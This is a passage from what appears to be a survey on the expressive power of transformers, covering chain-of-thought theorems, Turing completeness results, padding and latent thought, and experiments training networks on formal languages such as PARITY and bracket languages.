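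The position of the hidden text also matters when a user supplies a prompt. A generator that chooses its own formula or product can pick the solution or factors first. If the user supplies the formula or product, any hidden text comes after it, so the generator must compute the solution or factors.

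## What generated intermediate steps add

Hidden text that follows a user's input can hold partial results, but it comes too late to hold a solution chosen in advance. Most theorems about this chain of thought treat the network as a recogniser that always generates its top-scoring symbol and accepts the input if the last symbol is "accept".

### Writing the parity after each bit

PARITY shows how this helps. For the input 10110, the network writes 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even:

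| Step | Input bit | Previous parity | Parity written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last parity is 1, so the model outputs "reject" at the sixth step. Each step combines only two bits, whereas a single pass would have to combine all n bits in a fixed number of layers.

The previous parity is easy to find because it is the latest symbol in the text, but finding the right input bit is harder. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to find it without position encodings. At step k, a head attends evenly to the start marker and the k − 1 parities written so far, so the marker receives 1/k of the attention. Input position i likewise computes 1/i by attending evenly to everything before it. Layer normalisation then turns each fraction x into a unit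 vector in the direction (x, 1, −x, −1). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the fractions are equal. At step 3, the second, third and fourth input bits get scores of 0.990, 1 and 0.997, so hard attention selects the third.

The gap between the best and second-best attention scores shrinks quickly, to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at step 100, so the proof allows precision to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof also assumes average-hard attention and a slightly generalised layer normalisation that can act on a chosen part of the vector.

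The same method works for any regular language if the network writes the automaton's state instead of the parity, and it takes n + 1 steps.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, it reads the cell under its head. A fixed table then determines its next state, the symbol it writes in that cell and whether the head moves left or right. Such a machine can run any algorithm.

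A transformer cannot overwrite a cell, because it can only add symbols to the end of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have it write a list of changes. Each generated symbol records one transition: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. To generate the next one, the network works out what the machine would now read:

1. It takes the current state from the latest generated symbol.
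2. It adds up all head movements, counting +1 for right and −1 for left, to find the head's position. Attention actually gives an average, but matching unit vectors removes the denominator, as it did for PARITY.
3. It finds the most recent step at which the head was on the same cell.
4. It reads the symbol written at that step and looks up the next transition in a feed-forward layer.

The following run uses only two cells:

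| Step | Sum of earlier moves | Last visit to this cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | blank | A | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | none | blank | B | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | step 1 | A | C | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | step 2 | B | B | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | step 3 | C | D | +1 |

At step 5, the network must read C, not A, although the head was on cell 0 at both steps 1 and 3. A small extra term in the attention score favours later visits. The input is on a separate tape, which the network reads directly from the prompt. This construction needs strict masking so that attention doesn't select the current position as the latest visit.

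A transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating one symbol per machine step, plus the symbols needed to write out the result. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer with n input symbols and t generated steps in time roughly proportional to (n + t)², because each of the n + t positions attends to all earlier ones.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial numbers of steps

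A logarithmic number of steps adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that networks with O(log n) steps and O(log n) bits of precision recognise only languages in L. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved tighter bounds by enumerating all possible chains. Ten binary steps, for example, give 1,024 chains. A circuit can check all the chains in parallel, find the one the network would generate, and output its answer. If the number of steps is O(log n), the number of chains is polynomial, so the circuit stays in the same class as for a single pass, which is AC0 at fixed precision and TC0 for fixed-point numbers with O(log n) bits. They left open whether the TC0 bound also holds for floating-point numbers with that many bits.

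Transformers can recognise every regular language with a linear number of intermediate steps. This includes tracking shuffles of five objects, which a single pass cannot do with O(log n) bits unless TC0 equals NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that any language recognised in linearly many steps must be context-sensitive, a class that contains every language a machine can recognise with memory proportional to the input. A Turing machine must also be able to recognise the language in about n² time, ignoring logarithmic factors. So if some context-free language takes longer than that, no such transformer can recognise it in linearly many steps.

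A transformer can decide whether one node in a directed graph is reachable from another if it generates about n² intermediate steps. With polynomially many steps, transformers of this kind recognise exactly the languages in P.

Li and colleagues instead use each step to write the output of one circuit gate. The position encodings specify the next gate's type and inputs. For a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", the network given input 01 writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. Softmax attention and a fixed number of bits are enough if the vectors have O(log n) entries. Because the circuit can be different for each input length, polynomially many steps give P/poly, not P.

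| Steps | Languages recognised | Main assumptions | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(log n) | only AC0 | fixed precision, rounding after every addition | Li and colleagues |
| O(log n) | only TC0 | O(log n) bits, fixed-point numbers | Li and colleagues |
| n + 1 | all regular languages | average-hard attention, O(log n) bits, one set of weights | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| O(n) | all regular languages | softmax attention, fixed precision, separate weights for each length | Li and colleagues |
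| polynomial | exactly P | average-hard attention, O(log n) bits, strict masking, one set of weights | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial | exactly P/poly | softmax attention, fixed precision, separate weights for each length | Li and colleagues |

### Why more steps always help

These results leave open whether a slightly longer chain, for example n^1.01 steps instead of n, can let a transformer recognise more languages. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that it can. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, some languages can be recognised with O(r(n)^(1+ε)) steps but not with O(r(n)). The proof uses Merrill and Sabharwal's model and relies on no unproved assumptions.

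The argument starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. Converting transformers into Turing machines and back loses efficiency, so the theorem alone shows that extra intermediate steps add power only when the numbers of steps are very different, such as r(n) and r(n)⁹.

Le and colleagues narrow the gap by adding blank symbols to the input, which makes a fixed number of steps a smaller power of the input length. Suppose that r^(1+ε) steps were no better than r steps. Applied to padded inputs, this assumption implies that r^(1+2ε) steps would be no better than r^(1+ε). Repeating the argument eventually implies that r⁹ steps would be no better than r, which contradicts the first result. The proof shows that harder languages exist at every level, but it does not identify a natural task among them.

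### How many steps PARITY needs

For some tasks, one can prove a minimum chain length. By the enumeration argument of Li and colleagues, a fixed-precision network cannot recognise PARITY with O(log n) steps, because PARITY would then be in AC0, and it is not. A result Håstad proved in the 1980s gives a stronger bound. Constant-depth circuits without majority gates need a number of gates at least exponential in some fixed power of n to compute PARITY. A chain of T binary steps corresponds to a circuit about 2ᵀ times as large as one for a single pass, so T must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of n.

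The chain can still be shorter than n if the network is wide enough. Li and colleagues show that, with polynomially many entries per vector, each step can carry out any AC0 computation, such as looking up the parity of 20 bits in a table. At n = 1,000,000, the network could therefore process 20 bits per step and finish in about 50,000 steps.

Transformers with unique-hard attention cannot use this shortcut, because each head copies information from only one position. Bavandpour and co-authors proved in 2025 that the number of steps these transformers need for PARITY grows at least linearly with n. Writing the parity after every bit therefore uses the fewest steps possible, up to a constant factor.

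### Turing completeness with softmax attention

If the number of steps is unlimited, a network that can simulate Turing machines is Turing-complete, so it can recognise any language for which some program halts and accepts on exactly the strings in the language. Pérez and co-authors proved that transformers with average-hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision are Turing-complete. Softmax attention makes it harder to look up a single tape cell because it gives every position some weight.

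Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid this lookup by simulating a counter machine, which has several counters instead of a tape. The machine can change a counter by a fixed amount and test whether it is zero. The network writes one symbol per transition and never has to find a particular symbol, because a counter's value depends only on how often each transition occurs in the text so far. The counting formulas described earlier can express these values.

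For PARITY, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of 1s. With four 1s, the counter goes from 4 to 2 to 0, and the network accepts. With three, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the network stops without accepting.

This works for any language in which membership depends only on how many times each symbol occurs, and for languages whose letters come in blocks in a fixed order, but not for palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. For the languages these networks recognise, the automaton needed for inputs of up to n symbols has only polynomially many states. An automaton for palindromes would need exponentially many, because it would have to store the entire first half of the string.

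Jiang and colleagues overcome this limit with a relative position encoding, which changes attention scores according to a fixed relation between two positions. The network adds filler symbols until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes where each letter occurs in the input. It can then read the input as a set of numbers and run a counter machine on them. The same encoding works for every language, but the method is so slow that an input of 20 symbols over two letters requires more than two million filler symbols. The proof also multiplies attention scores by log n and allows feed-forward layers whose output jumps suddenly, which ordinary feed-forward layers cannot produce.

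### A fixed number of bits and a sliding window

Merrill and Sabharwal's networks need more precision as the text grows. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, showed that a network can keep its precision and number of parameters fixed if its context window, the stretch of recent text it can read, is long enough. With a window of s(n) ≥ n symbols for an input of length n, such networks recognise exactly the languages that a Turing machine can recognise with memory proportional to s(n).

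Their construction treats the window as a queue that holds the machine's tape. At each step, the network reads the oldest symbol in the window and writes a new one at the end, and the oldest drops out. Moving the head left may require copying the whole queue, so each machine step can take about s(n) generated symbols. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to O(s(n)^c) symbols, where c can be made arbitrarily small if the network has enough heads and layers. For a window of 1,000 symbols and c = 0.1, each machine step takes about 2 generated symbols instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

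The window therefore needs to be only as long as the memory a task requires, even if the chain is much longer. For example, to decide whether a formula is satisfiable, a network can try assignments one at a time and let old ones drop out of the window. The network uses average-hard attention, and its position encoding must change with the window's length according to a fixed formula.

### Blank symbols give more room but no extra depth

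A model can also receive extra symbols without generating them. Padding adds blank symbols, such as dots, after the input. The network processes them all in the same pass, so they add positions for parallel computation but no sequential steps.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when the input is padded with polynomially many blanks, fixed-precision networks recognise exactly AC0, and networks whose precision grows at least logarithmically recognise exactly TC0. Without padding, these classes are only upper bounds, because attention compares about n² pairs of positions while a circuit may have n³ gates or more. With padding, softmax and average-hard attention are equally expressive. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, provided a simple program can construct it. Each position must also have at least about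 log n bits so that the network can tell positions apart.

A fixed-precision network cannot recognise PARITY with any polynomial number of blanks, but it can if it generates n parities as intermediate steps. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain an experiment by Wei and co-authors, in which models prompted to write only dots before their answer did no better than models that answered directly.

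### Steps kept as vectors

A third option, called latent thought, is to feed the network's vectors back into it without choosing a symbol. In a looped transformer, the same layers process the entire sequence repeatedly. In Coconut, a method for language models, the final vector at one step becomes the input embedding for the next.

A token generated from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, whereas the vectors passed between latent steps can hold many intermediate results at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that latent steps can therefore compute a circuit layer by layer, while generated steps compute it gate by gate. For example, to combine 1,024 shuffles of five objects, a latent network can compose them in pairs, then pair up the results, and finish in about ten rounds. The obvious chain of thought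 applies the shuffles one at a time, which takes 1,024 updates.

Transformers with (log n)ᵏ latent steps and O(log n) bits of precision recognise exactly the languages in TCᵏ, which is defined like TC⁰ but with circuit depth (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of generated steps, they recognise only languages in TCᵏ⁻¹, because the enumeration argument compresses every log n steps into constant depth. Latent steps are therefore more powerful in this range if the two classes differ, which nobody has proved.

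Counting steps gives latent thought an advantage, because a looped transformer recomputes every position in each round, while a chain of thought adds only one position. Xu and Sato argue that the two kinds of step still take similar time on modern hardware, which handles parallel work well. They also allow their networks to be polynomially wide and to have different weights for each input length.

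### Chains with random symbols

Xu and Sato show that a network that samples its chain of thought at random can estimate the number of solutions to some problems, and sample from some distributions, in cases where deterministic latent thought cannot. This advantage comes from randomness, so it may not hold over latent methods that also use random numbers.

Hidden random symbols also remove a limit described in an earlier section. Without a chain of thought, rightmost-hard attention cannot define the distribution in which a hidden choice determines whether each further *a* has probability ½ or ¾. With one, the network can write the choice as a symbol and look it up before every later step, and a program then deletes the symbol from the final text.

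Nowak and co-authors generalised this idea in 2024. They showed that transformer language models with a chain of thought can define the same distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, which choose some of their transitions at random. This result is about generators in the strict sense because it concerns the probabilities of strings, not just whether they are accepted.

It is less clear which distributions are possible at realistic precision. Having only a limited set of probabilities at each step is not a serious obstacle. For example, a network can choose among three symbols with probability ⅓ each by writing two random bits, assigning a symbol to each of 00, 01 and 10, and trying again after 11.

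It is harder to control when generation stops. Du and colleagues' argument implies that long texts from a softmax transformer with bounded vectors must be exponentially rare. Hidden symbols also count as steps, so they do not remove this limit, and no such network can match every probabilistic Turing machine. Full equivalence therefore requires probabilities of exactly zero, unbounded scores or some other departure from bounded softmax. It is still an open question which distributions fixed-precision softmax networks can define with hidden steps.

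### Chains that end in a loop

Generated steps may add nothing when a transformer uses a fixed number of bits and no position encodings. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* proves this for floating-point networks with softmax attention, in which one part reads the input and another generates the output. For every input, the output either ends or eventually repeats one sequence forever, and no symbol occurs twice within that sequence.

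The generating part has the same weakness as formulas with the operator P, whose subformulas eventually stop switching. From then on, the next symbol depends only on the latest one, so the output starts to loop once a symbol recurs. The parities for the input 101010… are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. They do not fit this pattern, because a 1 is sometimes followed by 1 and sometimes by 0.

As recognisers, these networks can use only the number of times each symbol occurs in the input, counted up to a fixed limit. They recognise the same languages whether they generate intermediate steps or answer immediately. The paper notes that, by a similar argument, the output of decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, is also periodic.

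The constructions that gain power each break at least one of these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let precision grow, and Li and colleagues use position encodings. Li and Wang use position encodings and a sliding window, and the window allows a fact about the visible text to become false after it has been true.

### The case against trained networks being Turing-complete

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed softmax network with rotary position encodings can reproduce a Turing machine's output on inputs of every length when it is allowed to generate a chain of thought. They prove three negative results, each under different conditions.

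At fixed precision, no such network can reproduce a machine that gives a different answer for every number of repetitions of some part of the input. Arithmetic is an example, since 1 + 1 + … + 1 has a different value for each number of 1s. Rounding makes the position encodings repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero. This limit doesn't contradict Li and Wang's result, which uses hard attention and adjusts the position encoding to the window.

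The second result allows unlimited precision but requires the highest symbol score to exceed the second-highest by a minimum margin at every step. Changing one earlier symbol in a text of length n changes the final scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. If two inputs differ in one symbol and need different answers, their chains must diverge at some step. Before that step, the two texts differ only in that one symbol, so on long inputs their scores are too similar for both choices to have the required margin.

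In the chain for PARITY, the third parity must change whenever the third input bit does, however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal meet this requirement with hard attention, and Jiang and colleagues meet it with attention scores that grow with log n.

The third result drops the margin and concerns training. It concludes that a trained network has probability zero of reproducing the machine on all inputs, under three conditions:

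- There must be infinitely many inputs for which changing relatively few symbols, at most on the order of n^α with α < 1, changes the correct answer.
- The final weights must follow a continuous distribution, so that no individual setting has positive probability.
- The number of acceptable chains for each input must grow more slowly than about √n if α = 0, and more slowly still for larger α.

The proof varies only the constants added to the output scores. Whenever two chains diverge, the difference between two of these constants must lie in a narrow interval. The intervals shrink as inputs get longer, and if few chains are acceptable, the total range of suitable constants shrinks to zero.

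The first condition is mild, and PARITY meets it. The second does not hold for actual networks, because a weight stored on a computer can take only finitely many values. The third excludes networks that could reach the answer in many different ways. "Probability zero" refers to being right on inputs of every length, so a trained network could still be right on all inputs up to a very large length. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether unlimited-precision networks of this kind are Turing-complete when none of these restrictions applies.

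### Memory outside the network

Researchers also disagree about what Turing completeness should mean. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that it requires a single fixed system for inputs of all lengths. If the precision or the context window has to grow, they say, the theorem describes a family of models, much like a circuit family with one circuit for each length. The objection does not affect results that state how resources grow, such as the equivalence with P. It does mean that a model with a fixed window depends on the program around it to decide which text to keep and show the model.

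Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, shows that if a fixed-precision model receives only a limited amount of recent text on each call, and the program can only add to the record, the whole system is no more powerful than a finite automaton. The same holds for any fixed group of such models that copy visible text to one another.

If the program can also delete the latest block and reveal the one before it, the record works as a stack. One stack is enough to recognise balanced brackets of several types. With two stacks, the program can simulate any Turing machine, because one can hold the tape to the left of the head and the other the tape to the right. Qiao and colleagues likewise prove that finite-precision transformers become Turing-complete when a program calls them repeatedly and uses simple tools to update an external memory.

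## How experiments test recognition and generation

The theorems establish whether suitable weights exist. To find out whether training reaches them, researchers train small networks on formal languages and then usually test them on strings longer than any in the training data. They use four kinds of test, each of which bears on a different kind of theorem:

| Test | What the network must output | Theorems it bears on |
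|---|---|---|
| accept-or-reject labels | yes or no, after the whole string | recognisers |
| legal next symbols | the set of symbols that may follow, after every prefix | generators with yes-or-no outputs |
| string to string | a second string computed from the first | functions from strings to strings |
| known distribution | a probability for every next symbol | generators with real-valued outputs |

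### One network under four tests

The network for (ab)\* that looks only at the current symbol predicts the legal next symbols perfectly at every length. When it must instead accept or reject whole strings, it can at best accept the empty string and all strings that end in b, so it wrongly accepts abb and about half of all random strings.

In some string-to-string tests, the transformer never receives its own output as input. Such a test might, for example, require it to turn xxxx into abab. The transformer receives an x at every position, so it outputs the same symbol four times. A generator can produce abab easily because it takes each symbol it has written as input before producing the next.

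A network can allow the right symbols at every step without matching the target distribution. Suppose the target distribution stops with probability ½ at the start and after every b, while the network stops with probability 1/10 at those points. Both allow the same symbols, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is about 1.5 bits.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) point out in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* that a network that perfectly predicts the legal next symbols can also be used to classify strings. But a program outside the network has to check each symbol against the predictions, so a perfect score does not show that the network could classify strings in a single pass.

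### Recogniser theorems tested by prediction

Bhattamishra and colleagues proved theorems about recognisers, but their experiments tested next-symbol prediction. One theorem concerns strings with several types of bracket, where each type must balance on its own but the types may interleave, as in ([)]. In their construction, a head attends evenly to the string so far and computes, for each type, the number of unclosed brackets divided by the length. A later layer checks that none of these values was ever negative.

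The networks saw only valid strings and learned to predict the legal next symbols. The paper counts a language as recognised if a network does this perfectly. The task does not need the further layer that checks for negative counts, because the beginning of a valid string never has one. Networks with one layer and one head did well, and their attention outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with the predicted ratio. This supports the counting part of the construction but does not test the checking part.

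The study covered 27 languages, most of them with 10,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols. A test string counted as correct only if the prediction was right at every step. The table gives the percentage of correct strings, first at the training lengths and then in the next range of lengths:

| Language | No position encodings | With position encodings |
|---|---|---|
| two interleaved bracket types | 100 / 100 | 100 / 85.2 |
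| (ab)\* | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| (a(ab)\*b)\* | 7.8 / 0.4 | 74.6 / 3.1 |
| (aa)\* | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| PARITY | 22.0 / 0 | 68.7 / 0 |

LSTMs scored 100% on all five. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggested that transformers generalise on star-free languages of dot-depth 1 but not on more complex ones. Dot-depth measures how deeply an expression for the language has to nest concatenations.

Later work changes how these results should be read. According to this work, a fixed-precision generator without position encodings could in theory score perfectly on (ab)\*, which has dot-depth 1, but a recogniser without them could not. The paper also argues that networks without encodings cannot handle (a(ab)\*b)\*, because in a run of a's every position averages identical vectors and gives the same output. That argument fails if the string has a start marker, because uniform attention gives the marker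 a weight of ½ after one a and ⅓ after two, so the averages differ. Networks without encodings also came close to a perfect score on this language in Li and Cotterell's later recognition tests.

### Mapping one string to another

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, chose tasks with a single correct output. They avoided accept-or-reject labels because there is no general way to choose an adequate finite set of negative examples. They also avoided next-symbol probabilities because these depend on the lengths in the training data. For example, after an *a*, a two-letter palindrome must continue with *a*, but a three-letter one can continue with *a* or *b*.

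The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape as long as the input. Delétang and colleagues sorted 15 tasks by the same kinds of memory and trained 20,910 models on inputs of up to 40 symbols. They tested on lengths from 41 to 500 and reported the percentage of correct output symbols in the best run:

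| Task | Memory needed | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| are the first and last symbols equal? | states | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 50 |
| PARITY | states | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| position after moves on a five-place cycle | states | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 20 |
| reverse a string | stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 50 |
| write a string twice | tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 50 |
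| sort numbers from a fixed range | tape | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 20 |

Simple RNNs, which lack the LSTM's memory cell, reversed strings perfectly when given a stack and also duplicated them when given a tape. Transformers did not fit the Chomsky hierarchy, because they failed at some tasks that need only a finite set of states but succeeded at sorting, which is higher in the hierarchy. Delétang and colleagues suggested that the failures might imply hard limits on what larger models and more data can achieve.

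That goes further than the evidence. In the main experiments the transformers had no masking and produced the whole output at once, so the results are weak evidence about generators that read their own earlier output. The paper acknowledges that some other setting of the weights might have solved the tasks. The link to the Chomsky hierarchy is also loose, because the hierarchy classifies languages, not functions. The set of all strings over two letters is regular, and so is the set of their reversals, but reversing a string needs a stack. For the tasks with a one-symbol answer, such as PARITY, the test does amount to classification.

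### Training networks to accept or reject

In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) object that the theory is about recognisers while most experiments test something else. They address this mismatch by adjusting the experiments rather than the claims.

The method requires a way to sample strings from the language and a way to check membership. Half the examples are positive. To produce a negative example, the method either draws a random string or makes a few random insertions, deletions or replacements in a positive one, repeating this until the result lies outside the language. Random strings alone would make the task too easy, because most of them look nothing like the positive examples.

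The choice of negatives strongly affects scores. On long strings, the current-symbol network for (ab)\* accepts about half of the random negatives and nearly all of the lightly edited ones, so its accuracy is about 63%. A network that rejected every random string but accepted everything else would score 75%. The method also works poorly when almost every string is in the language. For example, it would rarely find a long negative for the language of strings over a and b that contain ab.

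Butoi and colleagues compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and masked transformers with sine and cosine position encodings. All had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. The comparison covered 18 languages, ranging from PARITY to correct binary multiplications. For each language, they trained the networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on 5,010 strings of up to 500.

The researchers also varied the validation strings, which determine when training stops and which version of the network to keep. With validation strings of up to 40 symbols, nothing in the data shows how to extend the pattern to longer strings, so the result reflects the architecture's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Validation strings of up to 80 symbols favour networks that generalise, which makes the test closer to one of expressivity. The table gives accuracy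 in per cent:

| Language | Transformer, mean (short validation) | Transformer, best (long validation) | RNN, best | LSTM, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first and last symbols equal | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| begins with 1 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MAJORITY | 97 | 100 (rounded) | 95 | 100 |
| (01)\* | 72 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| PARITY | 56 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| two bracket types, depth at most 3 | 70 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
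| w#w (a string, a marker, the same string) | 63 | 86 | 95 | 95 |
| binary multiplication | 70 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

One transformer column is an average of ten runs and the other is the best of forty, so the difference between them does not show the effect of longer validation strings alone.

The language (01)\* is (ab)\* with different letters. Transformers predicted its legal next symbols perfectly in 2020, but the best transformer here scored only 86% as a recogniser. The two studies differ in test lengths and network sizes, so this is not a controlled comparison. The theorem that rules out recognising (ab)\* assumes no position encodings, so it does not directly explain the result. However, the transformer did worst on strings one or two edits away from the language, as expected if it checks only part of the rule.

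The forty runs covered four training objectives. All four included the accept-or-reject loss, and three added language modelling, prediction of the legal next symbols, or both. The accept-or-reject loss alone was most often best, and objectives that included language modelling were best least often. This suggests that learning to generate a language does not reliably teach a network to recognise it. Predicting legal symbols was crucial for simple RNNs on the task of comparing the first and last symbols, while language modelling made LSTMs worse on PARITY.

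Some of Delétang and colleagues' rankings also changed. When comparing a string's first and last symbols, transformers averaged 99% accuracy with short validation strings, ahead of LSTMs at 83% and simple RNNs at 60%. When tracking moves on a cycle, recurrent networks had computed the final position perfectly, but all three architectures reached only 93% as recognisers. They had trouble with strings that had the right format but the wrong final position. Butoi and colleagues suggest that also having to check the format may make the task harder.

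### Learning a known distribution

In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) regard all three of these tests as indirect because language models define distributions. They generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata with 2 to 16 states and sampled 20,000 strings from each. They trained 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers on these strings and measured the KL divergence between each model and its automaton.

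The experiments examined the effect of the automaton's rank. Each state has a list of scores, one per symbol, which softmax turns into probabilities. If the rank is 2, every state's list is a linear combination of the same two lists. Borenstein and colleagues proved that a network whose output layer applies softmax to a linear map of its final vector can match the automaton's probabilities exactly only if that vector has at least as many entries as the rank. The divergence rose with rank and fell with vector size, as this bound suggests.

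For transformers, the expected length of the strings mattered even more. An increase of one standard deviation raised the divergence by 11.7 bits, compared with 3.2 for recurrent networks. Longer strings raise the divergence partly because it is a sum of the errors at every step, but that alone does not explain why the effect was more than three times as large for transformers. Automata with more randomness were easier to learn, perhaps because pure randomness is trivial to imitate.

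These automata give every string a positive probability, so the study does not test whether a network can exclude strings. The analysis also did not record whether an automaton counts in cycles, the property that separates what rightmost-hard attention can generate from what it cannot.

In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers learn the n-gram models that Svete and Cotterell's theorem shows they can represent. The experiments used 50,000 training strings per model and compared transformers with classic methods that count how often each symbol follows each history.

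In some of the models, every history had its own arbitrary probabilities. In others, histories shared parameters, so that similar histories had similar continuations. The table gives the KL divergence from the true model, where lower is better:

| Model to learn | Counting | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| arbitrary, n = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| arbitrary, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| shared, n = 6, 8 symbols | 2.4 | 4.6 |
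| shared, n = 4, 64 symbols | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| shared, n = 8, 64 symbols | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| shared, n = 12, 256 symbols | 89.9 | 34.0 |

An n-gram model with n = 6 and 8 symbols has 32,768 full histories. If their next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary, learning about one history doesn't help a network predict what follows another. Shared parameters let the network apply what it learns about one history to others, and in this setting transformers outperformed counting at n = 8 and n = 12. A simple neural network that reads exactly the last n − 1 symbols did better than the transformers.

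The large failure in the first row does not contradict the theorem, but training may not be the only cause. One of Svete and Cotterell's constructions uses a vector with an entry for every history, and a much narrower network may be unable to store an arbitrary table. Sparse attention gave a small but statistically significant improvement, which is in line with the theorem, since it covers sparse attention but not softmax.

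### Controlling how often a pattern occurs

A poor result on a pattern may only mean that the pattern was rare in the training data. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an automaton that has two branches. One generates runs of a's, and the other generates strings that begin with b and contain an odd number of b's, which is a form of PARITY. Making the PARITY branch more probable gives the network more examples of it but also changes the typical length of the strings, so either could explain a change in performance.

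The method fixes how many times a chosen transition occurs in the dataset, without having to change the automaton's probabilities. For every state of the automaton, it computes the probability that the rest of the string will use that transition exactly 0, 1, 2 or more times. It then assigns each string a share of the N required occurrences and samples strings with exactly those counts. The researchers also split the KL divergence by state, so that good predictions elsewhere cannot hide a failure on the pattern.

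As PARITY occurrences increased, the LSTM's error at the relevant state fell to about a tenth of the transformer's, while the transformer's error levelled off. The rarity of PARITY in the data therefore does not explain the transformer's difficulty.

Another experiment used random 50-state automata to compare data sets with different numbers of occurrences of a symbol. When the researchers sampled strings normally, the error first rose with the number of occurrences, peaking near 250, but when they fixed the number themselves, the error fell as it grew. Normal sampling had hidden the benefit of more examples because automata that rarely produce a symbol also tend to be easier to learn. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained networks of only one size per architecture and present the results as evidence about learnability, not expressivity.

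### Failures on longer strings

If a trained transformer fails on longer strings, its particular training procedure did not find weights that work at those lengths. Only a proof can show that no such weights exist. Success is more direct evidence about expressivity, because a perfect score up to length 500 shows that the trained weights work on the strings tested, though not that they work at every length.

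Experiments can still narrow down the cause of a failure. If an LSTM learns the language from the same strings, as LSTMs did with PARITY, the data contain enough information to learn it. A theorem is at least a useful guide to what training finds if transformers fail on the languages it excludes and succeed on those it allows. They largely did so in Li and Cotterell's experiments and in those on alternating blocks. PARITY is as hard to generate as to recognise, and transformers did badly on it in all four kinds of test. For (ab)\*, the theory gives different results for recognition and generation, and the scores also differed between tests.

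Position encodings commonly cause failures that have little to do with expressivity. Strings longer than those in training contain positions whose encodings the network has never seen. Delétang and colleagues found that the vectors after the first layer looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. On the interleaved brackets in Bhattamishra and colleagues' study, networks with one type of relative encoding scored 3.8% at lengths 101 to 150, while networks without encodings scored 93%.

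Position encodings cannot always be removed. In (aa)\* every symbol is the same, so without encodings or a start marker every position produces the same output. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore tested several encodings on this language. They removed the step that adds a layer's input to its output, so that the networks could not read the answer directly from the encoding. With standard sine and cosine encodings, the networks scored 1.3% even at the training lengths. With an encoding that alternates between +1 and −1, they scored 100% at both the training lengths and longer ones. Networks that learned an encoding for each position found a similar alternating pattern and scored 100% at the training lengths, but they scored 0% on longer strings because they had no learned encodings for the additional positions.

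## What the bounds do and do not say about language models in use

People often cite expressivity theorems in arguments about commercial language models, both to show that these models cannot do some task and to show that they can do anything. Five questions help to check whether a claim follows from the theorem behind it:

1. Is the theorem about a single pass, or about generation, where the network rereads what it has written?
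2. Does it apply at lengths that people use, or only as inputs grow without limit?
3. What kind of attention and how much precision does it assume?
4. Does it depend on an unproved assumption, such as TC0 ≠ NC1?
5. Does it show whether suitable weights exist, or whether training finds them?

The fifth question rarely has a complete answer. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a partial theory of which functions a transformer can learn from short inputs and still compute correctly on longer ones. In the idealised network it uses, only about log N bits of information about the first half of an input are available to the computation on the second half, where N is the length of each half. Checking whether the two halves are identical requires far more bits, so it is not among the functions the theory covers.

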